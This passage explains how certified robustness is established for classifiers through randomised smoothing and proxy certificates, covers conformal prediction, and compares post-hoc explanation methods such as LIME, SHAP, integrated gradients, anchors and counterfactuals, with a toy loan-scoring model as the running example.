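| L2 radius | Best σ | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
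| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. Seven years later, LipNeXt uses a much larger network, but its deterministic certificates still cover only 22.4% at radius 1.

Training on noisy images is necessary in practice, although the theorem does not require it. A classifier trained only on clean photographs gives unstable answers on noisy ones, so no class wins the vote clearly. This makes smoothing hard to apply to a finished model. One remedy is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a single f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramer and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to predict the noise in an image.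 With an unmodified classifier behind the denoiser, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.

The denoiser also introduces errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that its output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate, so the damage grows with the noise level. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the results, which improved certified accuracy further. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one model to denoise and classify in a single step. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

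Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid the repeated runs. They run the network once, treat it as roughly linear around the input, and calculate how noise would spread through it. They then draw samples from the calculated distribution, which takes very little compute. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on the network's real vote. A confidence bound on samples from an approximation accounts only for sampling error, so the approximation's error must be bounded separately.

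### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives up part of the guarantee to save computation. It replaces the full certificate with a proxy, which runs the classifier on one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold. One noisy copy proves nothing about an individual input, so the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over a population. With a limit of 5%, an attacker who can move every input by up to r can get the proxy to approve a changed prediction in at most 5% of cases on average.

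To set the threshold, the user collects a few hundred clean, unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Only inputs that fail the certificate can be falsely approved. The user then adds noise to every input once and looks for the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the failures. The target must be stricter than 5% to allow for attacks. Under the bound from the smoothing proof, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), or 1.6% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may then approve at most seven that the full certificate rejected. At r = 0.5 the target is 0.41%, and the proxy may approve only one.

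At small radii, the proxy needs far fewer runs than the full method. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the full method needs 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy needs 51, including 50 to choose the label. The table shows how much using the proxy reduces certified accuracy.

| L2 radius | Correct and certified by smoothing | Correct and approved by the proxy | False approvals, as a share of all images |
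|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | none |

At radius 0.75 the target is so strict that calibration fails and the proxy approves no images. A variant that uses 20,000 runs on each calibration image, once, in advance, still works at that radius with a larger classifier, reaching 35.1% compared with 48.2% for full smoothing. Users can also fall back on the full certificate for images that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14 this approves slightly more images than smoothing alone (72.4% instead of 70.1%) because the proxy adds some false approvals. It needs 829 runs on average, so most of the saving in runs is lost.

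The method also works on text, where the noise is the random deletion of words. On a news-classification task, the full certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one inserted token (a word or part of a word), and the proxy approved 70.7%. Against five inserted tokens, the figures were 14.6% and 4.5%.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones, so false approvals can exceed 5% of the approved inputs. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, they made up 2.8% of all images but 6% of the approved ones. Among approved images, the rate was 12% for cats and 3.8% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as monitoring or checking large datasets. It would be a poor basis for telling one person that their decision is safe from manipulation.

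### Conformal prediction

All the certificates so far concern whether an answer changes, but as Cullen and colleagues stress, a stable answer can be wrong. Conformal prediction, the source of the proxy's calibration step, addresses correctness directly. It replaces a model's single answer with a list of answers, called a prediction set, and bounds how often the list leaves out the true one.

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a probability of repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

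1. Train the model, and set aside 99 past applicants whom it has not seen and whose outcomes the lender knows. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each of them a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome.
3. Choose an error target, here 10%, and sort the scores. With n cases and a target of α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the lender takes the 90th smallest score.
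4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose score would be no higher than that threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the list contains every outcome with a model probability of at least 0.3. An applicant with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a list with one entry, "on time". An applicant with 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07 gets "on time or late". When the prediction is a number, such as a house price, the score can be the size of the error, and the list becomes an interval around the prediction.

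The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 99 calibration cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, is therefore 90% on average. In general it is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

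The argument does not depend on the model's quality, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. If a lender's sets nearly always contain all three outcomes, the guarantee still holds, but the lender learns almost nothing about which outcome to expect.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the lender has only one. With 99 calibration cases, the lender's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

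### Coverage for groups and individuals

Average coverage can hide a group for which the method works badly. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to a majority with 94.4% coverage and the rest to a minority with 50%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the correct answer for half of the minority.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage at every individual input, whatever the population, and still give useful sets when inputs are so detailed that the same one practically never occurs twice. Suppose a method did guarantee this, and consider one applicant. A second population is identical to hers except that people almost exactly like her all default. If such people are rare enough, 99 calibration cases will almost never include any of them, so the method almost always receives the same data in both populations and gives her the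 same set. In the second population, that set must include "default" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore do so in the first population too, even if people like her always repay there. The same argument applies to every other outcome, so each one must appear in her set at least 90% of the time. For numerical predictions, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

One solution is to require coverage within each group. Group-conditional methods, the simplest of which is Mondrian conformal prediction, compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. The minority in the example would then get 90% coverage too. This requires more data. For a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine calibration cases, and with only nine the threshold is the largest score among them, which one odd case can determine. With fewer, the set must include every outcome.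 Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which would need at least 9,216 cases even if the cases were spread evenly. The lender also has to know which group an applicant belongs to. If the model is less accurate for the minority, equal coverage gives its members larger sets, which are less useful as predictions.

Populations also change, which breaks exchangeability. If only the mix of applicants changes, the lender can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose young people make up 10% of past applicants but 30% of new ones. Each young calibration case then gets a weight of 3 and each older one a weight of about 0.78. The guarantee still holds if these weights are right, but the lender usually has to estimate them. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 10 of the 99 calibration cases are young applicants, the weighted sample is worth only about 68 equally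 weighted cases.

Weighting does not help when the same kinds of people start to behave differently, for example when a recession makes reliable borrowers default. The lender can recalibrate on recent cases, but must first wait to see whether those loans are repaid. Proxy certificates avoid this wait because they concern the stability of the prediction, not its truth, and so need only new inputs. Another approach adjusts the error target after each observed mistake. This can keep the long-run error rate near 10% without any assumption about the population, but it requires prompt feedback and allows long runs of errors.

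A lender can also accept some loss of coverage. If the chance of every event differs by at most 4 percentage points between the old and new populations, coverage drops from 90% to no lower than 86%. But the lender seldom has a reliable way to measure that difference.

### Every input, one input, or the average

"Guarantee" thus covers claims that differ in what they apply to and where chance enters. The table's last column gives the largest average number of failures that each guarantee allows in 10,000 uses.

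| Method | What it guarantees | Allowed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | For every x′ within ε of x, the decision is the same | 0 |
| Randomised smoothing, α = 0.1% | For this x, with probability at least 99.9% over the noise, any radius it certifies is valid for every x′ within it | 10 |
| Proxy certificate, α = 5% | On average over inputs, calibration sets and noise, at most 5% of cases are approvals of a changed decision, even under attack within r | 500 |
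| Conformal prediction, α = 10% | On average over new cases and calibration sets, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time | 1,000 |

Where the failures can fall matters as much as their number. In randomised smoothing, the only randomness is the noise that the user draws, so the 0.1% limit applies to each input separately. No group of applicants can have a higher failure rate, and an attacker who cannot predict the noise cannot choose an input for which the limit fails. In conformal prediction, who applies is also random. All 1,000 failures could fall on the same 1,000 people, a tenth of the population, who would then have no coverage while everyone else had 100%. An attacker who can choose or alter the inputs breaks the exchangeability assumption, so the 90% coverage guarantee no longer holds. The proxy certificate is in between, because it still holds if an attacker alters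 each input slightly, but not if the attacker changes which inputs arrive.

An average guarantee can be enough for a bank that wants to limit its total losses, because an error counts the same whichever applicant it affects. An applicant who wants to know whether the prediction about her is reliable needs a guarantee for her case, or at least for a group of similar people large enough for calibration.

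## How post-hoc explanation methods work

Explanation methods try to give an applicant a reason for the lender's decision, which none of the guarantees so far does. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Other explanations are rules or nearby cases with a different outcome. The toy lender gave a score of 1.6 to the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.4. Five families of methods explain that score differently, even though their arithmetic is correct.

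### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a function simple enough to read. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person understands, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. Each part is either present or absent.
2. Create many variants by removing parts at random, and query the model on each.
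3. Give each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select at most K parts and fit a linear function of them to the model's outputs, minimising the weighted squared error.

The output is one coefficient for each selected part.

In the toy case, suppose an absent score is set to zero. The network outputs 1.6 with both scores present, 1.6 with income alone, 0.4 with savings alone and 0 with neither. If the weight halves for each missing score, the best fit has coefficients of 1.33 for income and 0.13 for savings. With equal weights, they are 1.4 and 0.2. If the user varies the scores slightly instead of removing them, so that income always stays above savings, the coefficients are 2 and 0. The user must choose the parts, their replacements, the distance, σ and K, and LIME has no principle for making most of these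 choices.

LIME can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But LIME explains image classifications by listing patches of the image, and no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's linear fit can also be poor when the model is highly non-linear near the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the fit matches the model's outputs on the samples.

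### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it. The participants are the d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

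where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. If the features arrive in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the output when feature i arrives.

Zero again stands for absence, and the toy network's two inputs can be added in either order. Adding income first raises the output by 1.6, and adding savings then changes nothing. Adding savings first raises the output by 0.4, and adding income then raises it by another 1.2. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 1.4 and savings contribute 0.2.

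An exact calculation requires the output for all 2^d sets, which is more than a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and fits a linear function, as LIME does, but it uses different weights. Lundberg and Lee derived these weights so that a fit over all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values. In the toy case, they force the fit to be exact when both scores are present and when neither is, and they give the other two variants equal weight. LIME's usual weights do not force an exact fit in those two cases, so in the version where the weight halved, its fitted score for the applicant was 1.64 instead of 1.6.

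The Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies four axioms. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none (efficiency). Features that contribute equally to every set must receive equal attributions (symmetry). A feature that never changes v must receive zero (dummy). If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's attribution must be the sum of its attributions under those two functions (additivity).

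The toy example shows why only one division satisfies all four axioms. Its value function is the sum of three functions: 1.6 whenever income is present, 0.4 whenever savings are present, and −0.4 whenever both are. Efficiency and the dummy axiom assign the 1.6 to income and the 0.4 to savings. Symmetry splits the −0.4 equally between them. Additivity then gives income 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and savings 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The proof for any number of features follows the same pattern.

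Anyone who accepts the axioms and a particular v must therefore accept these numbers, but this does not show that the axioms suit the question. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention about fairness, and nothing inside the network corresponds to the 0.2 that each feature loses. The axioms also give no guidance on choosing v, and that choice can change the sign of an attribution.

### What an absent feature means

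A zero score is an unusual baseline, because few real applicants have no income and no savings. Suppose we instead compare the applicant with one at (0.4, 0.8), whose score is 1.2. Income now receives 0.6 and savings −0.2, which add up to the difference of 0.4 between their scores. The value for savings is negative because she has saved less than the other applicant.

The comparison is often with a whole population, and there are then two ways to treat an absent feature. The interventional version keeps the present features and fills in the absent ones from other applicants, even if the combination is unrealistic. The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the values of the present features. Suppose half of all applicants have scores of (0.8, 0.4) and the other half (0, 0), so the average output is 0.8.

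| Features known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Savings 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Resulting attributions (income, savings) | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

In this population, anyone with savings of 0.4 has an income of 0.8, so knowing either score reveals the other. The conditional version therefore gives them equal credit. It would still do so if the lender replaced the network with the formula 2a, which ignores savings. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because savings change the conditional v even when they do not change the model's output. The interventional version would correctly give savings zero credit for that formula, but to do so it has to query the model about an applicant with savings of 0.4 and no income, who does not exist in this population.

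Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but propose estimating it as if the features were independent, which amounts to using the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that specialists still disagree about which to use. Some recommend the interventional version for nearly all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Others prefer the conditional version in risk management because they do not trust a model's output on impossible inputs. For an auditor who wants to know what the lender's model does with savings, the interventional version is better, as long as its artificial applicants are not too unrealistic.

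### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is (2, 0) for this applicant. It requires the least computation of any attribution for someone with white-box access, but it gives only local information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

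Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The user has to choose the baseline, which for images is often a black picture. With that baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on the pixel being black.

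On the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), income is always higher than savings, so the gradient is (2, 0) all the way. The attribution is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for income and 0 for savings. Shapley values average the results from two other routes between the same points. One route raises income to 0.8 and then savings to 0.4, and the other raises savings first. Sundararajan and colleagues note a similar difference for the function min(x₁, x₂) and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". With the baseline (0.4, 0.8), however, both methods give 0.6 for income and −0.2 for savings.

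Integrated gradients satisfy their own axioms, including completeness (the attributions add up to the change in the output) and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). Researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfy such axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, corrected the theory with four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfy within a class of attribution methods. Shapley values and integrated gradients can therefore each be unique under their own axioms and still give different attributions for the same applicant.

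### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is nearly sufficient for a model's decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives examples from a model that predicts whether loans will go bad. One anchor, a credit score of 649 or below, led to a prediction of a bad loan. Another, a credit score between 649 and 699 combined with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000, led to a prediction of a good one.

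The user supplies a method for generating variants of the input, a target precision τ and a permitted failure probability δ. A rule's precision is the share of variants satisfying it that get the same decision as the original. Its coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy it, which is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. The search starts with an empty rule. At each step, it tries adding each available condition and keeps the most precise resulting rule. To save queries, it focuses them on the leading candidate and its closest rival. It stops when a rule's precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Among rules that pass, higher coverage is better.

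Suppose that in the toy case all pairs of scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The network approves 62.5% of them, which is the precision of the empty rule. The rule "savings of at least 0.4" has a precision of 71%, and the rule "income of at least 0.5" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. But if τ is 95%, "income of at least 0.45" also passes, with a precision of 95.2%. It counts as the better anchor because its coverage is higher, at 55%. Yet the network refuses the applicant at (0.45, 0.5), who satisfies this rule.

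Anchors have an advantage over lists of coefficients because they show where they apply. However, the Alan Turing Institute warns that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, needs many queries, and may find no rule if the precision target is too strict. A rule's precision also depends on the variants used to measure it, so a rule that is 95% precise among artificial applicants may be less precise among real ones.

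### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, and obtain better ones in future. The method searches for the smallest change to the original input that would change the decision. The user chooses how to measure the size of a change and which features may change.

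For the approved applicant at (0.8, 0.4), the nearest point on the boundary has an income of 0.5 and the same savings. She is still approved there, but would be refused if her income dropped any further. The distance of 0.3 is the same exact radius that a verifier is meant to bound from below. Every counterfactual bounds it from above, because a refusal at some distance proves that the decision is not stable within any larger radius.

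In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call the nearest input with a different decision a strong counterfactual and any other input with a different decision a weak one. Practical search programs often find only weak ones. The lender gave the rejected applicant a weak counterfactual by telling her that savings of 0.6 instead of 0.3 would have been enough. If her income was 0.4, she could also have got the loan by raising it to 0.5, a change one third as large. The weak counterfactual may still be more useful to her if she can save more but cannot get a pay rise.

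### Why the answers differ

| Method, applied at (0.8, 0.4) | Income | Savings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | Change in the output per unit of a small change in the score |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0 | Contribution as both scores rise together from zero |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.2 | Average contribution when the scores arrive in random order |
| Shapley values from (0.4, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.2 | The same, compared with a poorer applicant who has saved more |
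| LIME, weight halving | 1.33 | 0.13 | Coefficients of the best linear fit to four variants |
| Anchor, 100% precision | at least 0.5 | any | A condition that guarantees approval |
| Counterfactual | just below 0.5 | unchanged | The smallest change that brings a refusal |

An applicant who asks whether her savings mattered could hear that they did not, that they helped slightly or that they hurt her. Each answer is correct for a different question, so an explanation that doesn't state which question it answers can easily mislead her.

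Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens with real data by comparing LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. One test used a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk ratings from seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The methods agreed even less on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on what the methods rated. LIME and Kernel SHAP rated whole segments and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rated single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

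Some of this disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions, so a low correlation between the pairs does not show that either is wrong. This difference matters because people use the methods interchangeably. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

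Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from the first group, pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed using a measure of fidelity to the model.

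These samples are small, but choosing the more intuitive explanation is a bad habit regardless of how common it is. Explanations are most valuable when a model does something unexpected, and a user who prefers intuitive ones would have dismissed the finding about the word "Posting". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that their explanations agree. Users would then not have to choose, but agreement produced by training is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

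### Interpretable models as an alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that need no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few meaningful terms. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, well over half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

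She also argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Conditional Shapley values similarly assigned importance to savings in a model that did not use them.

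Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that imitate a model, such as ProPublica's or LIME's, but weaker against counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with an income of 0.5" can be exactly true without reproducing the network, and one query can confirm it. But it reveals nothing about the rest of the policy. Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple, which gives Rudin some theoretical support.

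Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and for such data she calls the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. However, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in their paper on anchors that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suited to text or images.

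Newer evidence suggests that building interpretability into language models may reduce their performance only modestly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. A layer just before the output splits the prediction into contributions from human-readable concepts and an unlabelled remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the interpretable design carried a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. These are the developer's results for its own product, and 8 billion parameters is small for a language model today. More importantly, the layer makes only the last step readable.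 A large transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present, and the concepts do not reveal how it does this.

The other objection is that many opaque systems are already in use. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work on any classifier, including future ones, and an outsider often has no alternative to such a method. The Austrian customer whom Dun & Bradstreet rated a bad risk could not make the firm use a simpler model. Rudin thinks the main obstacle is commercial, because a company cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy, and she expects only policy to overcome it. But her argument is hard to answer when a lender is choosing a new model for a table of meaningful features, unless the lender has tested a simple model and found it clearly less accurate.

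## What an explanation allows its reader to conclude

A loan applicant usually reads an explanation to draw conclusions about other cases, such as what would happen if she saved more, or whether the lender would approve someone similar. Even a correct explanation of her own case may not support such conclusions. Günther and colleagues expressed this concern as a mathematical test, and others have proved related limits for feature attributions and rankings. Some explanations are not subject to these limits because they come with a proof.

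### Which models an explanation rules out

The test starts from what the reader already knows about the model, expressed as a set G of functions that the model might be. She then learns the output f(x₀) for her own input, which leaves

G_predict = {g in G : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

The explanation E reduces this further to

G_explain = {g in G : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

The explanation is informative if there is a positive chance that, on a large random sample of other inputs, G_explain allows fewer combinations of outputs than G_predict does. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, both allow the same combinations.

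The toy network gives 1.6 to the applicant with scores (0.8, 0.4), with a gradient of (2, 0). If she believes that the lender uses a linear formula, w₁a + w₂b + c, she can infer from the gradient that w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0, and from the score that c is 0. She would then calculate everyone's score as 2a. The explanation is as informative as possible, but her conclusion is wrong because the network isn't linear. It gives the applicant at (0.4, 0.8) a score of 1.2, not 0.8.

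Suppose instead that she knows only that the score is a differentiable function. One can change any such function that gives her 1.6 so that its gradient at her input is (2, 0), without changing her score or any score outside a small circle around her input. The circle can be small enough to exclude any finite list of other applicants, so she learns nothing about their scores from the gradient.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test. "The lender approved you because your score was 1.6" is true of the model but adds nothing to the prediction. Günther and colleagues obtained these results for the main methods:

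| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one of limited steepness | Limits on the steepness and on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
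| Anchor, precision 100% | | Only that the model is a tree, of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a Lipschitz constant and the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Only that the model is a tree, or a continuous or differentiable function |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP values depend on far more of the model than a gradient does. They depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If income and savings are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to people who share no value with the applicant and still produce the same SHAP values for her.

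A reader who knows an applicant's nearest counterfactual, the closest input that gets a different decision, can conclude that everyone closer to her gets the same decision she does. A perfect robustness certificate provides the same information. Most search programs, however, find a counterfactual without establishing that it is the nearest, so their results don't support this conclusion.

A limit on complexity lets the reader extend an explanation to other cases. If the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, then at a distance r the score differs from the gradient's prediction by at most βr²/2. With β = 1, the applicant could work out that an income 0.2 lower would give her a score between 1.18 and 1.22, still an approval. The toy network has no such β, because its gradient jumps from (2, 0) to (1, 1) where savings overtake income, and other ReLU networks have similar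 kinks. But she can still extend the explanation to nearby cases if the gradient is stable around her own. Here it stays at (2, 0) as long as income and savings each change by less than 0.2. If the lender told her this, she could calculate her score after any such changes.

A Lipschitz constant also extends a weak counterfactual to nearby applicants. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant at (0.4, 0.3) that savings of 0.7 would have given her a score of 1.1, and that no score changes by more than twice the distance moved. She can then conclude that the lender approves everyone within 0.05 of (0.4, 0.7).

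Günther and colleagues proved that, with one exception for overlapping anchors, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. The results also hold when the provider is honest and calculates everything exactly. A model's simplicity helps only if the reader knows about it, so explanations are less informative when the provider keeps even the type of model secret. The test is also easy to pass, because an explanation only has to rule out some behaviour in one tiny region.

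### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a reader can tell from an attribution how the output responds to one feature near her input. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the output from a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

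Two hypothetical lenders score applicants on income alone. Lender A's score is always twice the income. Lender B's score rises from 0 at an income of 0 to 1.8 at 0.7, then falls to 1.4 at 0.9. Both lenders give a score of 1.6 to an applicant with an income of 0.8. With an income of 0 as the baseline, completeness and linearity require an attribution of 1.6 to income for both lenders, yet a small pay rise would raise her score with lender A and lower it with lender B.

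Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any number and any behaviour in an interval around the input, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. The proof requires a baseline that includes cases outside the interval and a class of models rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the interval with linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

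The result limits any statistical test based on the attribution alone. Suppose the reader's test returns "falling" with probability q when the attribution is 1.6. It is right about lender B with probability q and about lender A with probability 1 − q. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. In general, the test's specificity (its worst success rate on models of one kind) and its sensitivity (its worst success rate on models of the other kind) add up to at most 1.

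Anyone who can query the model has a better option. One query at an income of 0.9 returns 1.8 from lender A and 1.4 from lender B, which settles whether a rise of 0.1 would help. For the question of whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues propose n random queries. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, this test never reports an effect that is absent, and it detects one of size ε with probability

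1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten features.

### Feature rankings that change with retraining

A lender that retrains its model on the same data may get a different ranking of the features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

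Suppose income (a) and savings (b) were almost equal for all past applicants. Two training runs with different random starting weights might produce one network that computes 2a and another that computes 2b. Both fit the data equally well. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and savings first for the other, so it is not stable. A stable ranking must either be unfaithful to one of the networks or tie the two features, which makes it incomplete.

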